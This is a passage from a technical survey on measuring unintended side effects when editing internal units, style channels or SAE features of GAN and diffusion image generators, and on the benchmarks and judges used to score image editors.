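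Another option is to count the pixels that change noticeably. Li and Chu (2026), in *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, convert both pictures to greyscale, blur them slightly, and calculate the share of pixels outside the edit box that differ by more than 15 levels out of 255. In the example above, this "spill rate" would be zero if every outside pixel changed by 4 levels. If a single block covering a tenth of the outside area changed by 40 levels and the rest did not change, the mean would still be 4, but the spill rate would be about 10%. The measure is good at finding patches of strong change but misses a faint tint, or a change of colour that leaves the brightness the same.

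Comparing pixels also requires the two pictures to line up. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) examined edits by Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, including one that replaced a red bus with a yellow taxi. Even an edit to one object changed the viewpoint, scale, texture and lighting elsewhere, and the paper concludes that maps of the differences depend on how the pictures are aligned and what threshold is used. A sharp edge that moves by one pixel can produce a large difference that nobody would notice. This is less of a problem for unit interventions in a GAN, because the same generator draws both pictures on the same grid.

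### Scoring every attribute again

For faces, researchers often measure attributes such as age with a classifier. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, look for directions in the space of latent codes that each change one attribute. They move 2,000 codes along a direction and score every attribute before and after. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, use the same test:

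Δs_k = (1/n) Σ [F_k(G(z_i + αu_j)) − F_k(G(z_i))]

Here u_j is the direction for attribute j, α is the size of the step and F_k is the classifier's score for attribute k. (Doubinsky and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, but their tables treat an increase as positive.) The result is the intended effect if k is the attribute someone meant to change, and a side effect otherwise. The same table would work for interventions on units.

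Doubinsky and colleagues compared three ways to find a "glasses" direction in a Progressive GAN trained on celebrity faces. They used 2,000 codes and a step of 0.2. In the table, a positive gender score means more male and a positive age score means younger. The last column gives the average size of the three side effects, ignoring their signs.

| How they found the direction | Glasses | Gender | Smile | Age | Average side effect |
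|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a random sample of faces | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.23 |
| The same, minus its overlap with the other directions | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| From a balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The ordinary direction for glasses makes faces more male and older almost as strongly as it adds glasses. Most of the generated faces with glasses are older men, so a direction that separates faces with glasses from those without also reflects age and gender. The balanced sample has roughly equal numbers of every combination of attributes, which removes most of the link between glasses and these other attributes.

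Both corrected directions also add glasses less strongly, and weaker edits usually have weaker side effects. Dividing the average side effect by the intended effect gives 0.59 for the ordinary direction, 0.27 after removing the overlap and 0.20 with the balanced sample. Both corrections cut the ratio by more than half, so weaker edits alone don't explain the improvement.

Changing one attribute can affect a second more than changing the second affects the first. Shen and colleagues found that adding glasses made faces look much older, while making faces older hardly added glasses. A single correlation between age and glasses would not show this difference.

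The main weakness of this measurement is the classifier, which was trained on celebrity photographs in which glasses and age are also correlated. It might score a face as older just because of the glasses. That probably explains only a small part of the −0.29 change in age score, because the balanced direction added glasses nearly as strongly and changed the score by just −0.07. Pasting glasses onto unedited faces and measuring the change in age score would test this directly.

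The table also leaves out anything without a classifier, such as the background. Doubinsky and colleagues partly make up for this with a face-recognition network, which can detect that someone looks like a different person even when the four listed attributes stay the same.

### Controls

In StyleGAN, the pictures made before and after the change need the same per-pixel noise as well as the same random code. Otherwise, hairs that move because of different noise will count as side effects.

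The next control compares the chosen units with an equal number of random ones. FID is too coarse for this, so the comparison should use the difference between each picture and its edited version. The random units should be about as active as the chosen ones at the edited positions and change by a similar amount. Setting a unit to zero does nothing if it was already at zero, so a random set of mostly inactive units would make any other set look harmful by comparison.

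A third control is to vary the strength of the edit. Shen and colleagues found that small steps from a balanced starting point worked well, but that a large enough step made the face no longer look like the same person. Measuring only one strength can therefore make a method look very precise or very crude. A fairer way to compare two methods is to plot the side effect against the intended effect for each, then compare their side effects at the same intended effect. The comparison should cover changes in both directions. Cherepkov and colleagues found that the FID of generated cars worsened much faster when they shrank the wheels than when they enlarged them, probably because the training photographs include cars with big wheels but none without wheels.

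Side effects should be measured on many randomly chosen pictures. If an intervention badly damages one picture in 100, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no damaged picture, while a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Even with a large sample, researchers can miss the damage if they report only the mean. If one picture in 100 changes by 50 grey levels outside the edit region and the others don't change at all, the mean change is only half a grey level. Reporting the worst 1% as well would reveal the damage.

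### When the segmentation network is wrong

A segmentation network can count only what it has a label for. Bau and colleagues found a unit in a living-room generator that consistently responded to white stripes at the top and bottom of the picture, like the borders of a widescreen film. The network had no class for such shapes and gave the unit no confident label. Reflections could cause a similar problem. If the network labels the reflection of a window as part of the table, the measurement misses the change. If it labels the reflection as a window, the side effect is counted as part of the intended result.

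The networks that label the contents of pictures learn from ordinary photographs, so they can mislabel distorted ones. When Bau and colleagues analysed bedrooms generated by an older model, WGAN-GP, some pictures were so distorted that the network mislabelled them, and the analysis wrongly matched units to "sky", "ground" and "building". Ignoring units whose most strongly activating pictures had an FID of 55 or worse removed these false matches. But in a study of side effects, the same filter could remove the most serious distortions.

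### Benchmarks with a known answer

Comparing the edit with a picture of the correct result can distinguish a correct shadow from an error, which none of these difference measures can do. Recent benchmarks make this comparison for image editors, which are complete systems that follow written instructions. The benchmark scores don't identify the units responsible for a mistake, but researchers could use the same methods to score unit interventions.

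Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausibility*, built a benchmark called VeriEdit-Bench from 153 graphics, charts, web pages and slides. Because these are drawn by computer code, the researchers can change one thing in the code, such as a colour, and produce the exact target picture. The editor sees only the original picture and the instruction. The 1,740 edits have four scores from 0 to 100:

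- fidelity: how much closer the edited area gets to the target
- preservation: how well the rest matches the original
- localization: whether the change covers the right area and stays within it
- magnitude: whether the change has the right strength and direction

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. An editor that leaves the picture unchanged gets a perfect score for preservation but zero on the other three, so its overall score is zero.

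On VeriEdit-Bench, GPT-Image-2 has the best overall score, 47.1, and a preservation score of 84.5. FLUX.1-Kontext preserves more (91.6) but has a fidelity of only 3.8 and an overall score of 8.8. It would have ranked first if only preservation were scored. The benchmark measures unintended change precisely, but its charts and slides are a poor test of whether an editor handles lighting in a room correctly.

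Videos can supply a reference for real scenes. *PhyEditBench* (2026) has 238 cases from real videos, each with the starting picture, two intermediate stages and the result. It also has 35 synthetic cases that deliberately break physical laws. These may help distinguish editors that can follow an unusual instruction from those that default to what usually happens.

*BeyondMasks* (2026) tests methods for removing objects from videos. Most methods removed the object, but many left its shadow, reflection or other effects behind, so the paper argues for evaluating a removal as a causal intervention.

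### Asking whether the shadow is right

The other approach is to ask a model that can interpret pictures. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) contains 900 edits whose results depend on light, mechanics or changes of state such as melting. People marked the areas where the evidence should appear, such as a reflective surface. GPT-5 wrote four or five yes-or-no questions about each edit, and people checked them. A model then answers the questions from the marked area of the edited picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. Pu and colleagues separately measure PSNR outside the predicted edit area.

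| Editor | Correct overall | Correct for reflections | PSNR outside the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 67.1% | 68.1% | 21.7 dB |
| Nano Banana Pro | 66.2% | 70.3% | 23.0 dB |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, with extra training | 62.1% | 71.2% | 21.9 dB |
| GPT-Image-1 | 61.1% | 62.4% | 15.5 dB |
| Bagel | 45.1% | 49.4% | 28.4 dB |

Further training on pairs of pictures from synthetic videos raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score for reflections from 62.9% to 71.2% and also improved preservation. No editor in the test scored above 63% in the category that covers shadows. Bagel preserved the background best of the five editors in the table but got reflections wrong half the time. GPT-Image-1 was better with reflections but altered much more of the picture.

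More detailed instructions made this tension clearer. When the instruction for a reflection edit also described the expected result, Bagel's score rose from 49.4% to 62.4%, but PSNR outside the edit fell from 33.1 to 18.7 decibels. The typical error therefore grew from about 6 to 29 brightness levels. Pu and colleagues attribute such losses to a trade-off between realism and preservation. Part of the loss may come from correct changes, because a new reflection outside the predicted edit area also lowers PSNR. But a reflection covering 5% of the region outside the edit area would have to change the brightness there by about 130 levels to cause the whole error, so Bagel probably also changed things it should have left alone.

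Other benchmarks have different rules for what counts as unintended. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,200 requests from real users and introduces PVC-Judge, a model trained to identify which of two edits better preserves what should stay the same. It agreed with experts on 81.8% of pairs, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.1. For edits to objects, its training examples came partly from SSIM, LPIPS and a third measure, all of which count any difference outside the edit region as bad, so the judge may have learned to penalise correct changes to reflections too. Nano Banana Pro comes first in a later overall ranking on this benchmark in *Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026), but that ranking doesn't isolate unintended changes.

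The scoring instructions in *Trust Your Critic* (2026) make an exception for direct physical consequences, such as wet ground after someone adds rain. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) has a judge check shadows and reflections and answer "no" when unsure. An approved shadow is then more likely to be correct, but the benchmark will also reject some correct ones. The same reflection could therefore lower an editor's score on one benchmark and raise it on another.

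The judges also need testing. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) looks for bias by adding cues such as a caption or sticker to edited pictures. It also has each judge rescore 200 pictures without cues to measure how much the scores vary on their own. If the difference between two editors' scores is smaller than this variation, it means little.

Li and Chu tried to automatically separate unintended changes that are errors from those that reflect knowledge. They had five image-editing models replace text inside a marked box in 200 pictures. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 had the lowest spill rate, 3.5%, and Nano Banana had the highest, 11.5%. Some of the changes outside the box made sense. For example, a model told to change a sign from "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore" also changed "Old Wang Special Noodles" on a distant menu to "Xinhua Special Noodles".

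Li and Chu used CLIP, a network that can score how similar two pictures are, to compare the edited text with each changed area. They called an area related if the similarity was above 0.80. Between 40% and 58% of changed areas were related, however far they were from the edit, and Li and Chu consider the distant ones direct evidence that the editor understands the world.

The result is much weaker than it appears, because any two pieces of text in these pictures have an average CLIP similarity of about 0.78, and the threshold of 0.80 is close to the median. About half of the areas would therefore count as related even if the editor had changed text at random. CLIP also compares how two areas look after the edit, not whether one change follows from the other. A correct shadow might therefore fail the test because it looks nothing like the object that casts it, and a misspelled price tag might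 pass.

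## Does a side effect show that a unit mixes several concepts?

Suppose that in tests on hundreds of kitchens, switching on the 20 window units consistently makes the worktops lighter, while switching on 20 random units doesn't. This could mean that the "window" units represent both windows and light worktops, but at least three other explanations fit the same measurements.

| Explanation | Why the worktop gets lighter | What would support it |
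|---|---|---|
| Mixed units | Some of the 20 units help draw light worktops as well as windows | In unedited kitchens without windows, those units are active on light worktops |
| Spread concept | A window is a pattern over many more than 20 units, and changing only part of it disturbs other patterns that share those units | Changing the whole pattern adds the window and leaves the worktop alone |
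| Later link | The units carry only windows, but later layers use them to calculate how light the worktop should be | Changing a later layer's weights removes the effect on the worktop but not the window |
| Abnormal values | The forced values put the later layers in a state that no unedited picture produces | The effect disappears when the units take values copied from an ordinary kitchen with a window |

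Several of these explanations can be true at once. If the worktop is far from the edited positions, later layers must carry the effect there. It is then unclear whether those layers link windows to light worktops or only pass on a signal that already represented both.

In one case, the evidence favours a link later in the network, because changing one layer's weights undid the reflections without disabling the window units. But no published study seems to have applied all four tests to a single side effect, so the evidence for each explanation comes from different experiments.

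### Mixed units, separate concepts

A unit can respond to several concepts even when the network represents those concepts separately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this happens when the directions that represent the concepts are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units.

Take an invented layer with two units, a and b, from which the later layers calculate two things:

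window = 0.8a + 0.6b

worktop brightness = −0.6a + 0.8b

In a kitchen where unit a is 4 and unit b is 3, the window has strength 5 and the extra brightness is 0. Setting a to zero leaves part of the window, at strength 1.8, and lightens the worktop, raising the extra brightness to 2.4. The two concepts are separable even though this result makes both units look mixed. Lowering a by 4 and b by 3 removes the window completely and leaves the extra brightness at 0.

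Real overlap occurs when a layer represents more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. With two units, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other. Three concepts overlap least when their directions are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart. Even then, a step of 2 along one direction changes a simple linear reading of each of the others by −1, and rotating all three directions together doesn't reduce this effect.

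Even then, the later layers may be able to tell the concepts apart, because they aren't purely linear. A single unit might be positive for windows and negative for paintings. An activation function that keeps only positive values can recover the windows, and the same function with the sign reversed can recover the paintings, as long as the two rarely occur at the same place. Shi and colleagues show more generally that this method recovers two such concepts almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear method misses at least half the variation in each. This works in ordinary pictures but can fail in edited ones. If the unit's value is −3 at a painting and someone adds 3 to insert a window there, the result is zero, so the painting disappears and no window replaces it.

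A mixed unit is therefore not proof of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about language models and adds that units can come to respond to several concepts even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own.

One unit in *GAN Dissection* appears to mix sofas and ceilings. People who saw the 20 pictures that activated it most called it a sofa unit. The segmentation method, which used 1,000 pictures, labelled it "ceiling" because most of its activity across them was on ceilings. Bau and colleagues mention it as one of five disagreements between people and the method. They don't report the effect of switching it off, so it is unknown whether the unit helps to draw both sofas and ceilings.

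### Concepts spread over many units

There is better evidence that objects are spread over several units, since the layers that Bau and colleagues dissected had 31 table units and 65 sofa units. These counts don't show how the units' roles differ. The 65 sofa units might be near-copies of each other, in which case switching off one would hardly matter. They might specialise in different parts, as in the conference-room generator that had separate units for people's heads and bodies, and switching off one would then damage a part such as an armrest. They might also specialise in different kinds of sofa, so that switching off one might remove only leather sofas. Since a match needs an IoU of just 0.05, some of the 65 may have little to do with sofas.

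Bau and colleagues used the kitchen window unit mentioned earlier to sort 800 pictures with large windows (more than 5% of the area) from 800 without. It was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and misclassified about 350 pictures. Because the unit is inactive in some pictures with large windows, it can't be necessary for drawing one.

The 78.2% figure also doesn't measure how much of a window would vanish without the unit, because a unit can detect a concept well and still contribute little to it. Shi and colleagues describe a comparable case in language models, where researchers found single neurons that detect French text. Removing one of these neurons raised the prediction error on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

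Insertions are also a problem when a concept is spread over several units. In *GAN Dissection*, the inserted values are averages over the places where the object occurs. Suppose that half of all windows have unit A at 4 and unit B at 0, and the other half have A at 0 and B at 4. The average is 2 for both. Each value is ordinary on its own, but no window in the generator's own pictures has that combination. The silent window unit suggests that the generator may have more than one way of drawing a window. If so, inserting averages could cause side effects that don't come from units mixing concepts.

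Most units have no label. In the kitchen layer with the window unit, 67 of the 512 units matched something with an IoU above 0.04. Of these, 19 matched objects, 41 matched parts of objects, one matched a material and six matched colours. The other 445 might mix concepts, or they might each represent something that the segmentation network has no name for.

### StyleSpace as the best case for separate controls

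The strongest evidence that a single internal number can control a single property comes from the style channels of StyleGAN2. The test that Wu and colleagues used to find locally active channels relies on the gradient, which is how fast each part of the picture changes when one adjusts a channel very slightly. They divided each picture into 32×32 cells and scored every region, such as the hair, by its overlap with the cells that had the largest gradients:

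overlap = |G ∩ M| / |M|²

M is the set of cells in the region, and G is an equal number of cells with the largest gradients. Squaring the denominator favours small regions. If 60 of 100 hair cells overlap, the score is 0.006, but if 12 of 20 mouth cells overlap, it is 0.03, although the share is 60% in both cases. Wu and colleagues did this deliberately, because a close match to a small region is more telling. The locally active channels are a minority in all three generators:

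| | Faces | Bedrooms | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-map channels | 6,048 | 5,376 | 5,952 |
| Locally active | 1,871 | 421 | 913 |
| Share | 30.9% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

None of the face generator's 3,040 colour channels passed the test.

A channel can fail the test even if it does only one thing. For example, a channel that sharpens the edges of whatever is in front might be active on the bed in one room and on a chair in another. A channel that changes the light in the whole room would also fail, as would one that acts on something the segmentation network can't label. The low share for bedrooms is also hard to interpret, because bedrooms vary much more in layout than the face pictures do.

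Passing the test doesn't prove that a channel controls a single concept either. A channel could change both the length and colour of hair without affecting the rest of the face. Since a gradient describes very small changes, a channel that passes could also affect other regions when someone turns it up far enough to be useful.

Wu and colleagues therefore changed the most local channels by larger amounts and looked at the effects. In the face generator, they judged that 37 of the top 45 channels (five for each of nine regions) had a meaningful effect, as did 62 of the top 90 and 103 of the top 180. The share fell from 82% to 57% as more channels were included. They call these judgements subjective. Some channels gave fine control, with separate ones for whether an ear is visible, for its shape and for an earring.

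### DCI scores

Wu and colleagues used three scores, known as DCI, to compare the styles with the generator's other internal numbers. Eastwood and Williams proposed these scores in 2018. Disentanglement is high if each number relates to at most one attribute, completeness is high if each attribute relates to at most one number, and informativeness is how accurately the numbers predict the attributes.

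They generated 500,000 faces and let pretrained classifiers score each one for attributes such as grey hair and smiling. For every attribute, they kept the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest. They then trained predictors on half of these and tested them on the other half. In the usual formula, the disentanglement of number i is

D_i = 1 + Σ p_ik log_K p_ik

where K is how many attributes there are and p_ik is the share of the number's predictive importance that goes to attribute k. A number that helps to predict only one attribute scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important numbers. Completeness works the same way with the roles of numbers and attributes exchanged.

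StyleGAN2 turns the latent vector z into an intermediate code w, from which it calculates the styles. With 31 attributes, the scores were:

| Internal numbers | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate code w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Styles | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The styles did best on all three. They also did best in a second comparison, against a version of w with a different code for every layer, where disentanglement was 0.63 for the styles and 0.54 for the codes. That comparison used other pictures and 25 attributes, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table. The drop from 0.75 to 0.63 for the same styles shows that the score depends on the pictures as well as on the generator.

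A channel can score high on this scale even if it mixes attributes. By the formula above, a channel that relates equally to two of 31 attributes scores 0.80, and one that relates equally to three scores 0.68. An average of 0.75 could therefore come from many single-attribute channels and a few badly mixed ones, or from channels that typically relate to two or three attributes.

The larger limitation is that DCI measures prediction. If older faces tend to have grey hair, a channel for wrinkles can help predict grey hair without influencing it. Shi and colleagues place successful prediction near the bottom of their ranking of evidence for claims about what a network represents. Showing that the network uses something requires an intervention.

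### Attribute Dependency

For each of 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues looked for channels whose values in faces with the attribute differed consistently from the average over all faces, then changed the top 30 by hand to see the effect. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that they considered a clean control, although their own list marks the one for earrings as "entangled with gender".

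In one of the ten failures, no single channel made a face younger, but there were separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, all of which go with age. In this generator, "young" seems to be a combination of simpler properties, each with its own control. Someone who turned up one channel to age a face would get an incomplete result, and might wrongly conclude that the generator mixes concepts together.

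Among the successes, the same channel appears in the lists for both black hair and blond hair. One could say that it mixes two attributes, or that it controls one, the lightness of hair, for which the classifiers have two labels. Whether a unit counts as mixed depends partly on which list of concepts one starts from.

To measure side effects, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency (AD). They take faces that have little or none of the target attribute and change each one until the target classifier's raw score has moved by a fixed amount. They then record how far the scores for the k other attributes have moved:

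mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σ |Δl_i| / σ(l_i)]

Here Δl_i is the change in the raw score for attribute i, and σ(l_i) is the standard deviation of that score across faces. (The printed formula has no absolute value signs, but without them increases and decreases would cancel.) A second version, max-AD, takes the largest change instead of the average. If one attribute out of 30 moves by 0.9 standard deviations and the rest by 0.1, the mean is only 0.13, while the maximum is 0.9.

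As a control, Wu and colleagues also kept the face and changed only the random noise, which shows how much the classifiers' scores vary when the image barely changes. Single style channels had a lower mean-AD than two earlier methods, InterFaceGAN and GANSpace, at every strength they tested, and also a lower max-AD.

This is good evidence that some channels are much cleaner controls than those methods found. But the comparison covers only gender, grey hair and lipstick, which are all among the 16 attributes for which a clean channel exists, so it doesn't represent the average attribute, let alone the average channel. The classifiers also make mistakes. The lipstick classifier often failed to recognise lipstick on men, so Wu and colleagues used changes in the score and ignored whether the score itself was positive or negative.

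### Units that can vary independently

Researchers who search for one channel per concept assume that the single unit is the right place to look. Besserve and colleagues instead ask which parts of a generator one can change and still get a picture it could have made without the change. They call an intervention faithful if it always produces such a picture.

That depends on which combinations of values occur in unedited pictures. Imagine a layer with one group of units for windows, which can be on or off, and another for daylight, which can be bright or dim. If all four combinations occur, one can change either group freely. If bright daylight occurs only with a window, switching off the window group in a bright room creates a state that the generator never produces by itself.

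Besserve and colleagues call a group of units modular if every set of values that the group can take occurs together with every set of values that the rest of the layer can take. In mathematical terms, the set of possible states is a Cartesian product:

V = V_group × V_rest

If this holds, any change that keeps the group within its usual range is faithful.

The condition is very demanding for single units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping unit values between ordinary states always gives another ordinary state only if every combination of individually possible values occurs. For any such combination, each unit has its chosen value in some ordinary state. Starting from the first unit's state, copying in the second unit's value from its state, then the third's, and so on, produces the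 whole combination. If every swap gives an ordinary state, this combination must be one too.

Most shapes fail this test. If the ordinary states of two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary. But combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

Counting dimensions suggests that the Progressive GAN fails as well. Everything in its fourth layer depends on 512 latent numbers, so the layer can vary in at most 512 independent ways. If all 512 units were separate modules, each feature map could vary in only one way on average. A window unit's feature map must vary in more ways than that, because windows differ in height, width and position. At least some units must therefore vary together, and changing one of them alone will sometimes produce an abnormal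 combination.

Besserve and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They suggest that because the activity of many units may be closely tied together, groups of units, rather than single units, may be the right level for describing what a network represents.

### Swapping groups between pictures

To find such groups, Besserve and colleagues made an influence map for each unit, smoothed it, and kept the quarter of the picture with the strongest effect. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to sort the units into groups with similar maps. In a β-VAE face generator, sorting into three groups gave stable results. When they repeated the sorting on overlapping samples of the units, more than 90% of the shared units ended up in the same group. With four groups, the agreement was much lower.

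The experiment, called hybridisation, applies the swap used for an influence map to a whole group of units. The group takes its values from a second picture, and the other units keep theirs.

| Generator | Groups | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, faces | Background; face; hair | The swapped features appear and the rest keeps its structure |
| DCGAN, faces | Eyes and mouth with the top of the head; rest of the face; sides of the picture | The hybrids look good |
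| BEGAN, faces | Eye outline, mouth and nose; hair; eyelids and face shape | Clear transfer of features |
| BigGAN, many kinds of object | Three groups without fixed names | Objects appear in each other's surroundings, or blend |

In BEGAN and BigGAN, the researchers got better results when they swapped groups in two successive layers. The BigGAN examples include a teddy bear in a tree, from a swap between a teddy bear and a koala, and a creature with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour.

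For BEGAN, they also used FID to compare the hybrids with real photographs. The hybrids were between 2% and 16% farther from the photographs than the generator's ordinary pictures were, so the swaps did little damage to realism. But FID doesn't measure whether replacing the hair also altered the face, and the evidence on that question consists of examples.

The method also sorts units by where they affect the picture, so its groups reflect places more than concepts. In kitchens, where objects have no fixed place, the maps of a window unit and a cupboard unit might look much the same.

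### Must a faithful intervention be free of side effects?

According to a theorem by Besserve and colleagues, an intervention on a group of units is faithful exactly when it is "disentangled". Here the word means only that the change in the picture corresponds to a change in that group of units alone. The group doesn't have to stand for a single thing that a person would recognise, so the theorem doesn't rule out side effects from a faithful intervention.

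Suppose one group of units draws windows and makes the cupboards white, and it can vary independently of everything else. Switching it on in a brown kitchen adds a window and turns the cupboards white. The generator often makes white kitchens with windows, so the result is typical of its output. The intervention is faithful, but someone who wanted only a window would see the white cupboards as a side effect.

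The DCGAN result is a similar, real example. One of its groups covers the eyes, the mouth and the top of the head, which have no particular reason to belong together. Besserve and colleagues remark that DCGAN's groups fit high-level concepts less well, yet the hybrids still look good. Using that group to change someone's eyes would probably change the hairline too, and the face would still look quite normal.

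An edit can also be unfaithful without having side effects. If someone managed to put a door in the sky and nothing else changed, the result would still be a picture that the generator never makes on its own. Besserve and colleagues regard some unfaithful results as useful new combinations rather than failures.

The two goals may even conflict. Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, transferred single parts, such as a nose, from one StyleGAN face to another. They first grouped positions by their pattern of activity across all channels, and the groups matched eyes, noses and mouths in faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. This is further evidence that a pattern over many units can identify an object. To transfer a part, they copied the other face's styles to the target face for the channels most active in that part, stopping when the expected effect elsewhere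 reached a set limit.

Across 50,000 faces, changes to eyes and mouths stayed very local, but changing the nose also changed other parts of the face slightly. Collins and colleagues think these extra changes are needed to keep the face plausible. They compared their method with one that copies activations directly from one face into the chosen area of the other. That method kept changes strictly local, but the noses didn't fit when the two faces pointed in slightly different directions. Both methods had an FID of 5.4, even though the difference was visible in the examples.

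### Effects that exist only in edited pictures

When the combination of values is abnormal, an edit can bring in parts of the network that normally do nothing at that point. Grant and colleagues call these hidden pathways and give a small example. A later unit receives four values and computes

max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network has two classes of input. For class A, the four values are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and for class B they are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit's output is zero in all four cases. To turn B into A, someone adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output rises to 0.5. The network then classifies the input as A, as intended, but only because of a unit whose output is zero for every real example of A.

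Inserting a window by forcing 20 units to their average values carries the same risk. The worktop could become lighter through a pathway that never operates in unedited kitchens, in which case the change would not be evidence of how the generator normally handles windows and worktops. One could check this by recording which later units respond at the worktop after the edit and whether they ever respond that way in unedited pictures.

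Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention on language models, and all three moved the models' internal states away from those that normally occur. They stress that this is often harmless, because the difference may not affect what later layers compute. Their examples of harm come from small artificial networks, so it is unknown how often hidden pathways cause side effects in image generators.

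### Clean edits

A side effect alone doesn't refute the idea that a generator keeps its concepts separate. It is equally risky to infer from a clean edit that each unit controls a single concept. Suppose that unit A adds a window and lightens the worktop, and unit B adds a window and darkens the worktop by the same amount. Switching on both adds a window and leaves the worktop unchanged, so the edit is clean although each unit is mixed. Since most demonstrations change 20 units at once, this kind of cancellation could go unnoticed. The clean edit does show that the two units together can control windows separately from the worktop's brightness.

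The cancellation may also fail elsewhere. If a tiled worktop responds more strongly to A than to B, the same edit will lighten it. Grant and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an intervention seems to have no unwanted effect in some contexts but changes the network's behaviour in others. They note that ruling this out completely would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

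A more convincing test of the window units would change them one at a time as well as together, using values copied from other kitchens, in rooms with different worktops and layouts. If changing each unit added or removed parts of windows and little else, that would be good evidence that the individual units don't mix windows with other concepts. If only changing the whole group had this effect, windows would be separable from other concepts only at the level of the group.

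## Do diffusion models show the same side effects?

Diffusion models show the same side effects and have additional ways of producing them. Edits inside these models have changed a woman's necklace along with her expression, turned a woman into a man when the goal was only to add a beard, and altered pictures well outside the marked area. Most of these studies change SAE features instead of single units, so they also help test whether better-chosen directions avoid the problem.

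### Attention connects every position

An edit to one cell at the fourth layer of the Progressive GAN can spread at most 62 pixels beyond it. Diffusion models usually have no comparable limit because they contain self-attention, a step in which each position of the grid collects information from all the others. In the standard form, the new value at position p is

o_p = Σ w_pq v_q, where w_pq = exp(a_pq) / Σ exp(a_pr)

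Here v_q is a list of numbers computed from position q, and a_pq is a score for how relevant q is to p. The sums run over all positions q and r, so the weights w_pq are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose someone edits six positions of a 16×16 grid. If a distant position gave equal weight to all 256 positions, the edited ones would supply only 2.3% of its new value. But a trained model weights positions unevenly, and a tabletop might take a third of its value from a window on the other side of the room. Editing the window could then give the tabletop a sensible reflection or an unwanted change of colour.

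An edit can also change the weights. Suppose exp(a) is 1, 1 and 2 for three positions, which gives weights of 25%, 25% and 50%. If an edit raises the last number to 6, the weights become 12.5%, 12.5% and 75%. The two unedited positions now contribute half as much to the result.

Side effects can also spread through the prompt. Text-to-image models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and positions throughout the picture use these lists through attention. Changing the numbers for "woman" can therefore affect any part of the picture.

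### How an edit leaves its mask

In their D-Scope experiments, Xu and colleagues add a vector to the activations of one middle layer at every denoising step, but only at positions inside a mask. In the first step, everything before that layer is the same as in the unedited run, and the layer itself changes only inside the mask. Attention in the later layers then spreads some of the change to other positions, so the network's output also changes slightly outside the mask.

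The program uses that output to make the next, less noisy picture, which now differs outside the mask too. In the second step, even the first layer receives altered numbers there. The intervention then adds its vector again, and more of the change spreads outside the mask.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each step adds 1 to the change inside the mask and that 5% of the current change inside spreads outside:

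| Step | Change inside | Newly spread | Total change outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Between the first and fourth steps, the change inside grows fourfold and the change outside tenfold. The growth may be smaller or larger in a real network, which can remove a small change as if it were noise or amplify it. One-step generators avoid this accumulation but not the spread through attention.

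### Training and steering SAE features

Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on four of the 11 transformer blocks through which the prompt enters SDXL Turbo. Each block is a group of attention and feed-forward layers. For 1.5 million prompts, they recorded what each block added (its output minus its input) at every position in a 16×16 grid. This gave 384 million training examples per block, each a list of 1,280 numbers.

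The SAE's encoder finds the coefficients s, and its decoder rebuilds the original list h from them:

s = TopK(W(h − b) + c) and ĥ = Ds + b

The columns of D are the feature directions, and W, D, b and c are learned. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The main tests use k = 160, so each position's list is a sum of at most 160 of the 5,120 directions.

The strength α, by which the researchers multiply a feature's direction before adding it, is hard to compare between studies, partly because of classifier-free guidance. Many diffusion models run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

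output = u + w(c − u)

Here c is the output with the prompt, u is the output without it, and w is the guidance scale. Suppose the intervention changes a run's output by δ. Adding it to both runs changes the final output by δ, while adding it only to c changes the final output by wδ. Surkov and colleagues add the feature in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the run without, which changes the final output by (2w − 1)δ. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the same α could therefore change the final output by δ, 7.5δ or 14δ. SDXL Turbo doesn't use guidance by default, so the difference matters mainly when they apply the same features to the full SDXL model.

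### The SAE's own error

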